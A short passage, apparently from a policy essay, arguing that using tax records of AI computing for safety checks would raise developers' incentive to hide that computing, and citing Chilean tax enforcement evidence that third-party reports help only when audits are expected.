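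Using tax records for safety would also give developers a stronger reason to falsify them. At a rate of 3%, a developer that hides $100 million of computing saves $3 million. If declaring that computing would also trigger an evaluation that could delay its model, the developer would have much more to gain by hiding it, even at a tax rate of zero. Reports from cloud companies would make hiding it harder, but somebody would still have to check them. In Chile, suppliers of suspected tax evaders already knew that these customers might hold receipts, but they declared more only after the tax authority told the customers to expect an audit.
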